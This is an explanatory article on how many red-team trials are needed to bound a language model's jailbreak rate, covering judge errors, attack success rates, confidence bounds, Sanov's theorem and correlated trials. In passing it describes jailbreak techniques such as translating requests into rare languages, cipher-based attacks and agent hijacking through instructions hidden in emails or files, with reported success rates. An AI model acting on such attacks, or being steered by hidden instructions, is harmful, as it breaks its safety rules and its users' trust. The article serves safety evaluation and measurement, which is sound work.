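# How many red-team trials are needed to bound a jailbreak rate when the attacks are not independent

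## What a jailbreak rate is, and what it means to bound one

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a malicious attacker does. Attacks on large language models are often jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce output its safety rules forbid. Red-teamers used to report mainly which attacks had worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a shift towards reporting numbers, mainly the attack success rate. Developers now publish such results before releasing a model.

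A low observed jailbreak rate can be luck. If a red team fails in each of several hundred attempts, the model may be impossible to jailbreak, or it may be jailbroken once in a thousand attempts and happened not to be during the test. Statisticians have long known how many attempts it takes to tell such cases apart when each attempt is an independent draw from the same source. Red-team attempts are seldom independent in this way, because attackers reuse their material and learn from the model's answers.

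### From a request to a verdict

A trial is one attack attempt, the model's answer, and a verdict of success or failure. It starts from a harmful request, such as one for help with a fraud. The attacker turns the request into a prompt, perhaps by translating it, setting it inside a story or adding a string of characters at the end; sending it unchanged also counts as an attempt. After the model answers, a judge (a person or a program) compares the answer with the original request and records 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for none. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats attacker, model and judge as a single random process, since each can behave differently on a second run. The model builds its answer by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from a probability distribution, so the same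 prompt can be refused once and answered in full the next time.

A measured jailbreak rate depends heavily on the judge that decides which attacks succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with the same 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when the judge was a keyword search, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak. When a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the same attack succeeded in 4 cases. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. More careful judges also define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six of them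 with human labels and found that JADES agreed with the labels best and that HarmBench and StrongREJECT also did well.

Judge errors distort the measured rate most when the true rate is small. If α is the true rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If α is 1 in 1,000 and a judge recognises 90% of jailbreaks but flags 1% of harmless answers, the measured rate is near 1.1%. That is about eleven times the true rate, and nearly all of it consists of false alarms. A team can remove false alarms by reading every flagged answer. Missed jailbreaks are harder to catch because few teams reread thousands of answers marked harmless. If a judge misses half of the jailbreaks, a true rate of 1 in 500 appears to be 1 in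 1,000.

### One attempt or many

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of trials that succeed. A second measure, ASR@N, is the share of requests that the attacker breaks at least once in N attempts. For a single request with a fixed chance p of success per attempt, and attempts that do not affect one another, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that when p is 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success, although no single attempt becomes more effective.

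Researchers often report either measure simply as "ASR". Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack had a rate of 89% and another had a rate of 31% on the same model. The first rate was based on 392 answers to each request, sampled under many different settings, and the second on one answer. If an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts at a request, the probability of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 98%, so the two percentages can't be used to tell which attack is better.

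ASR@N also depends on how difficulty varies across requests. Feng and colleagues give each request a hidden success probability and average the formula above over all requests. Suppose two models both have an ASR of 1%. On the first, every request succeeds 1% of the time. On the second, one request in a hundred succeeds every time and the others never do. ASR@90 is about 60% for the first model and still 1% for the second. Real attacks show the same effect. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text had a lower success rate than a rival attack at one attempt but a higher one by fifteen attempts.

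Tests of agent hijacking, a related attack in which instructions hidden in an email or a file take over an AI agent, show how much real targets can vary in their resistance to attack. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that the average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, all 25 would fail less than once in a billion times. Some of the tasks, or some of the settings in which the testers tried them, must have resisted nearly every attempt.

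### Three quantities under one name

"Jailbreak rate" can mean the average success rate over the distribution from which the red team draws its attacks. It can also mean the chance that an attacker gets the model to comply with a given request within N attempts, or the success rate of the best attack that exists. These three rates can differ greatly for the same model.

Suppose a red team has a pool of 1,000 attack templates and picks one at random for each trial. Each template is a fixed text into which the attacker can insert any request. Against the model being tested, 999 of the templates never work, and the remaining one works 90% of the time, whatever the request.

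| Quantity | Value for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Average over the tested distribution | 0.09% |
| Chance of breaking a given request in 100 random attempts | 8.6% |
| Chance of breaking a given request in 1,000 random attempts | 59% |
| Success rate of the best template | 90% |

All of these figures are correct. The first describes an attacker who tries one template blindly, and the last describes an attacker who knows which template works. A red team that ran 1,000 trials against this model would have a 41% chance of seeing no successes.

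Measurements on real models show a milder version of the same spread. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 variants of an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then sends the request in it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the variants succeeded on an average of 2.69% of 100 requests, while the best variant succeeded on 17%, so reporting only the average would understate the best variant's success rate about sixfold. At least one variant worked on 43% of the requests, which means the variants succeeded on partly different requests.

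The best variant in a test is only the best of those someone thought to try. When NIST staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new hijacking attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 11% to 81%. They built the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the rise did not come from selecting attacks that happened to work on the tasks measured. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the third quantity, but failed trials give no upper bound unless something links the attacks in the test to the ones outside it.

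An average jailbreak rate can describe either a fixed list of requests or the wider population of similar requests. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes the same distinction for a model's accuracy on questions, and finds more uncertainty in accuracy on the wider population because chance also affects which questions are chosen. A team can learn the average over its own 50 requests almost exactly by repeating them often enough, and still know little about requests it did not write.

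### What an upper bound asserts

An upper confidence bound is a number U that a tester computes from the results by a rule fixed in advance. The rule has error probability δ if, whatever the true rate is, U falls below it in at most a fraction δ of repetitions of the whole test. With δ = 0.05, at most one test in twenty yields a bound that is too low in the long run. This guarantee applies to the rule, not to any single result. Claiming a 95% chance that a particular model's rate lies below a particular bound would require a prior belief about the model. A developer who publishes such bounds for twenty kinds of harm has to allow for one of them being too low.

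To find the bound, the tester calculates the probability of a result as low as the observed one at each possible rate, and discards the rates for which that probability is below δ. The highest remaining rate is U. Suppose δ = 0.05 and none of 520 independent trials succeeds (AdvBench, a widely used public collection, has 520 requests). At a true rate of 1%, the probability of no successes is about 0.5%, so the tester can discard 1%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 the probability is 59.4%, so a model with that rate would pass the test more often than not. In this example, U is 0.57%, or roughly 1 in 174.

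*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version of this construction, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which divides the error probability between a lower and an upper limit. For the same 520 clean trials, its upper limit is 0.71%. The difference from the one-sided limit is small, but a reader comparing two published bounds needs to know which version each developer used.

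A count of zero is evidence against high rates, but it is compatible with many low ones, including rates that matter once a model has millions of users. There is also reason to doubt that a language model's rate is exactly zero, because the model draws its tokens at random. Nazeri and colleagues note that the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt may be extremely small but is rarely zero. They sampled answers to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Medicine has the same difficulty with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, advises readers of a drug trial with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, and at how many patients for how long. The first question corresponds to the quality of the judge, and the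 second to the number of trials.

### Independent draws, and four departures from them

The calculation for 520 trials raised the probability of failure to the 520th power, which assumes that the trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Trials are independent if the outcome of some does not change the probabilities for the others, so that the chance of two failures is the product of their separate chances. They are identically distributed if every trial comes from the same source with the same probabilities. Requests can still differ in difficulty. If the team draws a new request and a new template at random for every trial, each trial has the same probability of failure, averaged over the requests and templates it could draw, and the trials are i.i.d. They are no longer independent if the team uses one draw for many trials.

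Under i.i.d. sampling, a misleadingly low count becomes less probable with every further trial, and the speed at which this happens depends on how far the observed rate lies from the true one. The measure of distance that fits is relative entropy. For two probability distributions Q and P over the same outcomes it is

D(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)),

the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio between them. It is zero when Q and P agree and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. A trial has only two outcomes, so for success rates x and p the sum shrinks to the binary relative entropy:

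kl(x||p) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

For an observed rate of 1% and a true rate of 2%, the first term is 0.01 × ln(0.5) = −0.00693 and the second is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.01005, so kl(0.01||0.02) is about 0.0031 nats. Sanov's theorem, a result from the theory of rare events, shows that the probability of a result this misleading shrinks exponentially with the number of trials, at a rate of kl(0.01||0.02) per trial. Because that rate is so small, the probability takes hundreds of trials to shrink noticeably.

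Red-team trials depart from i.i.d. sampling in four common ways. First, a team may apply one template to a hundred requests. If the model has learned to recognise the template, all hundred attempts will fail, and the later failures add little evidence to the first. Second, repeated attempts at one request share that request's difficulty, so they are weak evidence about other requests. Third, the model's earlier answers in a conversation are part of its input, so a refusal in the first turn can alter the chance of success in the fifth. Fourth, attackers who learn choose each attempt based on earlier answers, so the distribution of attacks changes from one trial to the next. Kaur therefore counts a hundred such linked attempts as one trial.

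Suppose a developer wants to show, with δ = 0.05, that a model's jailbreak rate is below 1 in 1,000. The rate is the average over a tested distribution that the developer has described beforehand, with a fixed judge. If the trials are i.i.d. and none succeeds, 2,995 trials are enough, which is nearly six times the size of AdvBench. A red team could reach that total by applying 30 templates to each of 100 requests, by attempting each of 30 requests 100 times, or by running a few hundred long conversations. In every case the log would contain about 3,000 failed attempts, but these could come from as few as 30 independent draws.

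## The theory for independent trials

If each trial independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n trials fail is (1 − p)^n. A red team can use this formula to calculate how many trials it needs when none succeed. It needs more theory if the test permits some successes or the logs record more than success or failure. The general result comes from Sanov's *On the probability of large deviations of random magnitudes* (1957). It is part of large deviation theory, which studies events whose probability shrinks exponentially with sample size.

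### Sanov's theorem and its proof

Suppose each trial ends in one of k possible outcomes, and outcome a has probability P(a). If a red-team log records only success or failure, k is 2. If it also records which of 50 categories of harm each request belonged to, k is 100. After n trials, the observed shares of the outcomes form the empirical distribution of the test. Let E be a set of distributions, for example all those in which successes make up at most 1% of trials. Sanov's theorem states that, as n grows,

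(1/n) ln Pr(the empirical distribution lies in E) → −min D(Q||P),

where the minimum runs over all distributions Q in E. This minimum is the exponent. The chance of landing in E shrinks roughly as e^(−n × exponent), and the member of E closest to the true distribution P sets the pace, since the probabilities of members farther away shrink faster.

Landsman (2026), in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, proves the theorem for a finite number of outcomes by counting sequences. Take one particular sequence of n outcomes whose empirical distribution is Q. Outcome a occurs nQ(a) times in it, so the probability of the sequence is the product of the factors P(a)^(nQ(a)). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

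e^(−n[H(Q) + D(Q||P)]),

where H(Q) = −Σ Q(a) ln Q(a) is the entropy of Q. Every sequence with the same shares has this same probability, whatever the order of its outcomes.

It remains to count those sequences. If the true distribution were Q itself, the relative entropy would be zero and each sequence would have probability e^(−nH(Q)). Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so there are at most e^(nH(Q)) of them. Multiplying the number of sequences by the probability of each one cancels the entropy:

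Pr(the empirical distribution equals Q) ≤ e^(−nD(Q||P)).

For example, ten trials with one success can occur in 10 orders, and the bound on that number is e^(10 × 0.325), or about 25.8. At a true rate of 30%, the probability of exactly one success is 12.1%. The inequality gives 31.2%, which is too high by a factor of 2.6 because the bound overcounts the orders by that factor.

The set E may contain many possible empirical distributions. Each of the k counts is a whole number between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)^k possibilities in all. Adding up their probabilities gives

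Pr(the empirical distribution lies in E) ≤ (n + 1)^k × e^(−n × exponent).

A lower bound follows from similar reasoning. If the trials came from Q, then Q would be the most probable empirical distribution. At most (n + 1)^k empirical distributions are possible, so the probability of observing Q would be at least 1/(n + 1)^k. The number of sequences with shares Q is therefore at least e^(nH(Q))/(n + 1)^k, and their total probability under the true distribution P is at least e^(−nD(Q||P))/(n + 1)^k. The upper and lower bounds differ only by powers of n + 1. Because k ln(n + 1)/n tends to zero as n grows, both bounds lead to the same limit.

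The theorem requires that finite tests can come close to the minimum relative entropy. Csiszár, Cover and Choi (1987), in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning*, give the exact condition. For every large enough n, E must contain distributions that a sample of size n can produce, and their relative entropies must approach the minimum as n grows. A set containing only a success share of 1/√2 fails this condition. No finite test can end with that share, so the probability is zero at every n, although the formula gives a finite exponent. The sets that matter to a red team have the form "success share at most x", and they all satisfy the condition. This includes x = 0, because a test of any length can end without a success.

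### Prompt categories leave the exponent unchanged

A log with 50 categories has 100 possible outcomes per trial, and a reader might expect the larger number of outcomes to slow the rate at which misleading results die out. The chain rule for relative entropy shows that it does not. Write p for the true success rate and q for the success rate under a distribution Q. Let P₁ and Q₁ be the mix of categories among successes under P and Q, and let P₀ and Q₀ be the mix among failures. The probability of a trial's outcome is the chance of its verdict multiplied by the chance of its category given that verdict. The logarithm of a ratio of products splits into a sum, and so

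D(Q||P) = kl(q||p) + q D(Q₁||P₁) + (1 − q) D(Q₀||P₀).

The exponent for "observed success rate at most x", with x below p, is the smallest value this sum can take while q is at or below x. The last two terms are never negative, and both are zero if Q has the same mix of categories as P among successes and among failures. That leaves kl(q||p), which decreases as q rises towards p, so the minimum is at q = x and the exponent is kl(x||p), regardless of how many categories the log has. Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, derive the same expression for trials with two outcomes by applying Stirling's approximation for factorials to the binomial formula.

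The minimising distribution also describes what the log of a lucky test looks like. Csiszár and colleagues show that, given a result in E, the empirical distribution converges to the member of E closest to the truth, if there is only one. Suppose half of a team's requests come from a category with a success rate of 0.2% and half from one where attacks never succeed. In tests that end without a success, the first category makes up 49.95% of trials on average instead of 50%. This shift is too small to notice, so the log looks like that of a test on a safe model.

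The result concerns the average rate over all categories. A team that wants to bound the rate in each category needs enough trials in each one. If it divides 3,000 trials equally among 50 categories and sees no successes, its 95% upper bound on the average is about 0.1%, but the bound for each category, with 60 trials, is 4.9%. If the team wants all 50 bounds to hold at once with an error probability of 0.05, it can allow each an error probability of 0.001, which raises each bound to 10.9%.

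### Removing the counting factor

The proof of Sanov's theorem ignores the factor (n + 1)^k because it has no effect on the limit. In a test of realistic size the factor matters a great deal. For a log of successes and failures, k is 2, and a team that wants to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000 with δ = 0.05 would have to choose n so that

(n + 1)² × (0.999)^n ≤ 0.05.

This takes about 23,000 trials, nearly eight times the 2,995 that the direct calculation requires. With 50 categories and the factor (n + 1)^100, it would take about 1.4 million. All of the increase comes from the proof, which counts every empirical distribution that could have occurred, even though E contains only one when a two-outcome log has zero successes.

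The Chernoff bound avoids counting altogether. Scheutzow (2018), in *Basics of the Theory of Large Deviations*, derives it from Markov's inequality, according to which a non-negative random quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t. Scheutzow treats unusually high totals, and the same argument works for low ones. Let S be the number of successes in n trials and λ any positive number. Then S is at most nx exactly when e^(−λS) is at least e^(−λnx). A single trial contributes a factor to e^(−λS) whose mean is 1 − p + pe^(−λ). Because the trials are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, and Markov's inequality gives

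Pr(S ≤ nx) ≤ [e^(λx) × (1 − p + pe^(−λ))]^n.

This holds for every positive λ, so one may choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. For x between 0 and p, that value satisfies e^(−λ) = x(1 − p)/(p(1 − x)), and substituting it turns the expression in brackets into e^(−kl(x||p)). The result is

Pr(S ≤ nx) ≤ e^(−n kl(x||p)),

for every n, with no extra factor. As x goes to 0 the best λ grows without limit and the bracket approaches 1 − p, which recovers the exact probability of no successes.

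Csiszár's work on convex sets in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984) explains why the factor can disappear even when the log has many categories. A set of distributions is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member. The set of distributions with a success rate of at most x is convex, because mixing two of them cannot raise the success rate above x. Cattiaux and Gozlan (2002) note that exact upper bounds, valid at finite n, are known for compact convex sets.

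Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, gives a short proof of the Chernoff bound that requires no counting and applies to averages of independent quantities, including success rates. Let A be the event that the observed rate is at most x. The joint distribution of the n trials given A has relative entropy exactly −ln Pr(A) from the original distribution. Because the original trials were independent, this is at least the sum of the relative entropies of the n trials taken one at a time. Relative entropy is convex, so the sum is at least n times the relative entropy of the average of those n single-trial distributions. Given A, the expected success rate is at most x, so the average distribution has a success rate of at most x, and its relative entropy from P is at least kl(x||p). Hence −ln Pr(A) ≥ n kl(x||p), which is the Chernoff bound.

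### The budget

Setting the bound equal to the error probability δ and solving for n gives the number of trials a team needs if it intends to declare the rate below p whenever the observed rate is at most x:

n = ln(1/δ) / kl(x||p).

With no successes, kl(0||p) = −ln(1 − p), and the formula becomes exact:

n = ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)), rounded up.

| Rate to exclude | Trials without a success, δ = 0.05 | Trials without a success, δ = 0.01 |
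|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

A tenfold lower rate requires ten times as many trials, but reducing the error probability from 5% to 1% requires only about 54% more. In one calculation, Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most that is feasible. A test of that size with no successful attacks would exclude rates above roughly 1 in 33,400. A test with fewer trials than planned still gives a bound, but a weaker one. The largest of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, and a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 12.2% chance of getting through that many independent trials without a successful attack.

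Allowing some attacks to succeed greatly increases the number of trials needed, because the observed rate is then closer to the rate the team wants to exclude. Suppose a team wants to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000 but will pass a model with an observed rate of half that. The exponent falls from kl(0||0.001) = 0.0010005 nats to kl(0.0005||0.001) = 0.0001536 nats, and the number of trials needed rises from 2,995 to about 19,500, of which nine may succeed. If the team accepts an observed rate of 90% of the limit, the formula gives about 578,000 trials.

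These budgets are safe but larger than necessary. The Chernoff bound has the right exponent, but it overstates the probability at any n unless the number of successes is zero. In the test with 19,500 trials and nine permitted successes, the actual probability of passing a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 is about 0.7%, well under the permitted 5%. Summing the binomial probabilities directly shows that 12,000 trials with at most six successes are enough to meet the same standard at the same observed rate. The next table compares the two methods for excluding 1 in 1,000 with δ = 0.05. All figures after the first row are rounded to the nearest ten.

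| Successes permitted | Trials by the Chernoff bound | Trials by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 5,740 | 4,740 |
| 3 | 9,430 | 7,750 |
| 6 | 14,130 | 11,840 |

The team has to choose the permitted number of successes before the test begins. If it plans for none, sees one and then extends the test to 4,740 trials, it has had two chances to pass, and the probability of error is higher than 5%.

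### How often a good model passes

The error probability limits how often a bad model passes. A developer also cares how often a good model passes, which statisticians call the power of the test. Power is low when the test allows no successful attacks. A model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, gets through 2,995 trials without a successful attack only 22% of the time. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 74% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about 1 in 28,000, which is 28 times lower than the limit.

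The remedy is to run more trials and permit some successes. A test with about 19,440 trials and up to 12 permitted successes keeps the error probability at 5%, by exact calculation, and passes the model with a rate of 5 in 10,000 about 82% of the time. A team that sized its test by the Chernoff bound would run about the same number of trials but permit only nine successes, and the same model would pass only about 49% of the time. The exponent therefore gives the order of magnitude of the number of trials, but a team should use binomial probabilities to set the threshold.

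The test without successes also discards information when it fails. If a team sees one success in 2,995 trials, it cannot declare the rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But that result is 2.2 times as probable at a rate of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000, so it is mild evidence for the lower rate. Kaur shows that, in general, a single success favours the safer hypothesis once the test is large enough that the expected number of successes under the less safe one is clearly more than one. A clean result over the same 2,995 trials favours the lower rate by a factor of 4.5. By Kaur's calculation, a factor of ten takes 4,602 trials and a factor of a hundred takes 9,204. Determining which of two rates is more plausible therefore takes more trials than establishing a 95% bound.

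Comparing two models takes still more trials, because chance affects both measurements. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power and a one-sided error probability of 5%. AdvBench has more than the 299 requests needed to exclude a rate of 1% in a single model, but a comparison using AdvBench would detect that fall only 22.6% of the time.

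### Clopper–Pearson limits and the rule of three

The budget and the upper confidence bound answer the same question from opposite ends. A budget fixes the rate and gives the number of trials, whereas a confidence bound takes the number of trials and gives the rate. After n trials without a success, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit U satisfies (1 − U)^n = δ, or

U = 1 − δ^(1/n),

which is the zero-success budget solved for the rate. After 2,995 clean trials, U is just under 0.1%. With the two-sided version, reaching 0.1% takes 3,688 clean trials.

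When there are successes, the Clopper–Pearson limit is tighter than the Chernoff bound. For three successes in 3,000 trials, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.258%, while solving 3,000 × kl(0.001||U) = ln(1/δ) for U gives 0.314%. A team reporting a finished test has no reason to use the looser figure. The formula with kl(x||p) is more useful before the test, since it shows without any computation how the number of trials needed depends on the rate, the confidence and the permitted successes.

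Doctors use a shortcut to bound a risk when no events have been observed. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a complication absent from a series of n patients may still have a risk of up to 3/n, and recommended this formula for n above 30. The rule works because ln(1/0.05) is 2.996 and −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. It is always slightly conservative. For 30 patients it gives 10% where the exact limit is 9.5%, and for a rate of 1 in 1,000 it requires 3,000 trials instead of 2,995. The 3 applies at 95% confidence, and at 99% it becomes 4.6.

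Kaur bases her red-teaming sample sizes on this zero-event calculation, which she traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. No published red-team protocol appears to derive its budget from Sanov's theorem, so doing so is a new use of known mathematics rather than established practice. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the theorem in a proof about text that one model generates and another scores, which is unrelated to test size. When no attack succeeds, the theorem gives the same numbers as the zero-event calculation.

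### Unequal success rates do no harm

Real trials differ in difficulty. A team may decide in advance to run 60 trials in each of 50 categories, and the chance of success may be 1% in some categories and nearly zero in others. These trials are not identically distributed, so neither Sanov's theorem nor the formula (1 − p)^n applies directly. But as long as the trials are independent, the budget remains valid for the average rate.

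Let trial i succeed with probability p_i, and let m be the mean of these probabilities over the n trials. Independence makes the chance of no successes the product of the factors 1 − p_i. The geometric mean of a set of non-negative numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic mean of the factors is 1 − m. Raising both sides to the power n gives

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n) ≤ (1 − m)^n.

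If m is at least the rate the team wants to exclude, the chance of a clean result is therefore no higher than it would be with equal rates, and it can be much lower. In 100 trials that each succeed 5% of the time, the chance of no successes is 0.59%. If 90 of the trials never succeed and the other 10 succeed half the time, the mean is still 5%, but the chance of no successes is only 0.10%.

The same holds for tests that permit successes. Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, proved that, for a given mean rate, the probability of seeing at most a given number of successes is highest when all trials have the same rate, provided that number is at least one below the expected number. Every test in the tables above that permits successes meets this condition. For example, the test that permits six successes in 11,840 trials has an expected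 number of 11.8 at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The Chernoff bound also holds when rates differ, without any condition on the count, because the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means also applies to the factors 1 − p_i + p_i e^(−λ).

*The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019), a review of this kind of count, explains this through variance. With equal rates, the variance of the number of successes is nm(1 − m), and unequal rates reduce it by the sum of the squared differences between each p_i and m. The review compares this to surveys, where sampling from several communities gives a more precise average than sampling everyone from one group. A red team that fixes a quota for each category gains precision in the same way, but its bound applies to the mix of categories it chose. A developer who expects a different mix among real attackers has to weight the categories to match.

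All of these results assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a team draws one template at random from a collection in which one template in 1,000 always breaks the model and the rest never do, then uses it for all 2,995 trials. Each trial by itself has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, as in the first example. But the chance of no successes in the whole test is 99.9%, compared with 5% if the trials were independent.

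## The theory for trials that share a cause

If a red team draws one template at random and uses it in every trial, and that template either always works (with probability p) or never does, the chance of no successes is 1 − p for any number of trials. Because this chance does not shrink as trials are added, its exponential decay rate is zero, and a thousand trials give no more information about p than one.

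Most real templates work on some requests and fail on others. Working out how much information a second or a hundredth use of the same template adds requires a model of what the trials have in common.

### A hidden rate behind the trials

Trials are exchangeable if reordering their outcomes does not change the probability of the sequence. Uses of one template on randomly chosen requests are exchangeable, and so are repeated attempts at one request when nothing carries over between them. De Finetti's theorem states that any exchangeable sequence that could continue forever behaves as if a hidden success rate θ were drawn at random and i.i.d. trials were then run at that rate. *Large Deviations for Exchangeable Observations with Applications* (Chen, 2004) describes these two steps as the typical way such data arise. The trials are independent given θ, but the red team does not know θ, so each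 failure makes a low θ more plausible and lowers the probability the team should assign to success on the next trial.

The chance of no success in n trials is the average of (1 − θ)^n over the possible values of θ. Because (1 − θ)^n is convex in θ, this average is at least (1 − p)^n, where p is the mean of θ. Clustering therefore never makes a run with no successes less likely than it would be if the trials were independent with success rate p, and it can make one more likely.

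The exponent is −ln(1 − θ_min), where θ_min is the smallest rate that can occur, meaning that θ is never lower but comes arbitrarily close to it with positive probability. The average of (1 − θ)^n is at most (1 − θ_min)^n. For any small ε > 0, some fixed share s of the templates have rates below θ_min + ε, so the average is also at least s(1 − θ_min − ε)^n. After taking logarithms and dividing by n, the term ln(s)/n vanishes as n grows, and ε can be arbitrarily small, so both bounds give the same exponent. This holds however rare the templates with rates near θ_min are. If θ can be arbitrarily close to zero, the exponent is zero.

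Suppose half of the templates work 1% of the time and half work 50% of the time. The mean rate is 25.5%, and 11 independent trials at that rate are enough to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%. If every trial uses the same randomly drawn template, it takes 230, because that template may be one that works only 1% of the time.

*Large Deviations for Exchangeable Random Vectors* (Dinwoodie and Zabell, 1992) proves the general result that, under conditions on the set of possible hidden values, the exponent for any observed result is the smallest of the exponents that the individual values would give. In the example, the exponent for an observed rate x is the smaller of kl(x||0.01) and kl(x||0.5). This exponent is zero at 1% and 50% and positive in between, so a long test almost always ends near one of those two rates rather than near the mean. *Large and moderate deviations for the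 empirical measures of an exchangeable sequence* (Daras, 1997) proves results of this kind for the whole empirical distribution, the setting of Sanov's theorem.

### When the hidden rate has a Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). If θ has this distribution, then after j failures in a row the chance that the next trial succeeds is α/(α + β + j). Multiplying the corresponding chances of failure gives the probability of no success in n trials:

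Γ(α + β) Γ(β + n) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + n)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Feng and colleagues derive this formula for repeated attempts at one request and show that for large n it is close to

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × n^(−α).

The probability falls as a power of n rather than exponentially, because a Beta distribution always allows rates close to zero. When α is small, it falls very slowly.

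Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which makes the mean rate 1/11. At that rate, the chance of no success in 32 independent trials is 4.7%. For 32 attempts at a single request, it is 40%, and if all 32 fail, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1.1%, down from 9.1% for the first. Reducing the chance of no success to 5% takes about 6,630 attempts at one request. Reducing it from 5% to 1% takes 17 more independent trials, but about 364,000 more attempts at the same request. Belief about θ changes after each failure by Bayesian updating, which *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) derives as a limit by combining de Finetti's theorem with a conditional form of Sanov's.

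Spreading the attempts over even a few requests greatly reduces the number needed. The table shows how many attempts bring the chance of seeing no successful jailbreaks down to 5%, for the same α and β.

| Requests, drawn independently | Attempts at each | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6,630 | about 6,630 |
| 2 | 154 | 308 |
| 3 | 42 | 126 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 |
| 32 | 1 | 32 |

With one request, the test fails whenever the team happens to draw a very resistant one. With two, both have to be resistant.

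### The design effect

Survey statisticians met the same problem when they interviewed several people from one household or village. They measure the dependence with the intracluster correlation ρ, the correlation between two trials in the same cluster. For trials with a hidden rate θ, ρ equals the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p). In the Beta case this is 1/(α + β + 1), or 0.185 in the example above. When p is small, ρ is close to the chance that a second trial in a cluster succeeds given that the first one did. If ρ is 0.2, for example, a template that has worked once will work on about a fifth of further tries.

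The number of successes in a cluster of m trials has variance

m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the trials were independent, the variance would be m p(1 − p). Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a factor called the design effect, which comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. The effective number of trials is the actual number divided by the design effect. With m = 30 trials per template and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 6.8, so a team that needs 2,995 effective trials has to run about 20,400 actual trials, using 680 templates.

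However often the team uses a template, its effective number of trials never exceeds 1/ρ, which is five in this example. Reuse makes sense only when new templates are expensive. If a new template costs as much as C trials, the cost per effective trial is lowest at

m = √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ).

If a template costs as much as 100 trials and ρ is 0.2, the best number of uses per template is 20. Each effective trial then costs as much as 28.8 ordinary trials, compared with 101 if the team writes a new template for every trial.

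### Measured correlations

Several recent studies have measured ρ in tests of language models, mostly on tasks other than jailbreaking. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many variants of each school-level problem. Variants of the same problem had a correlation of 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, tasks from the same repository had a correlation of about 0.04.

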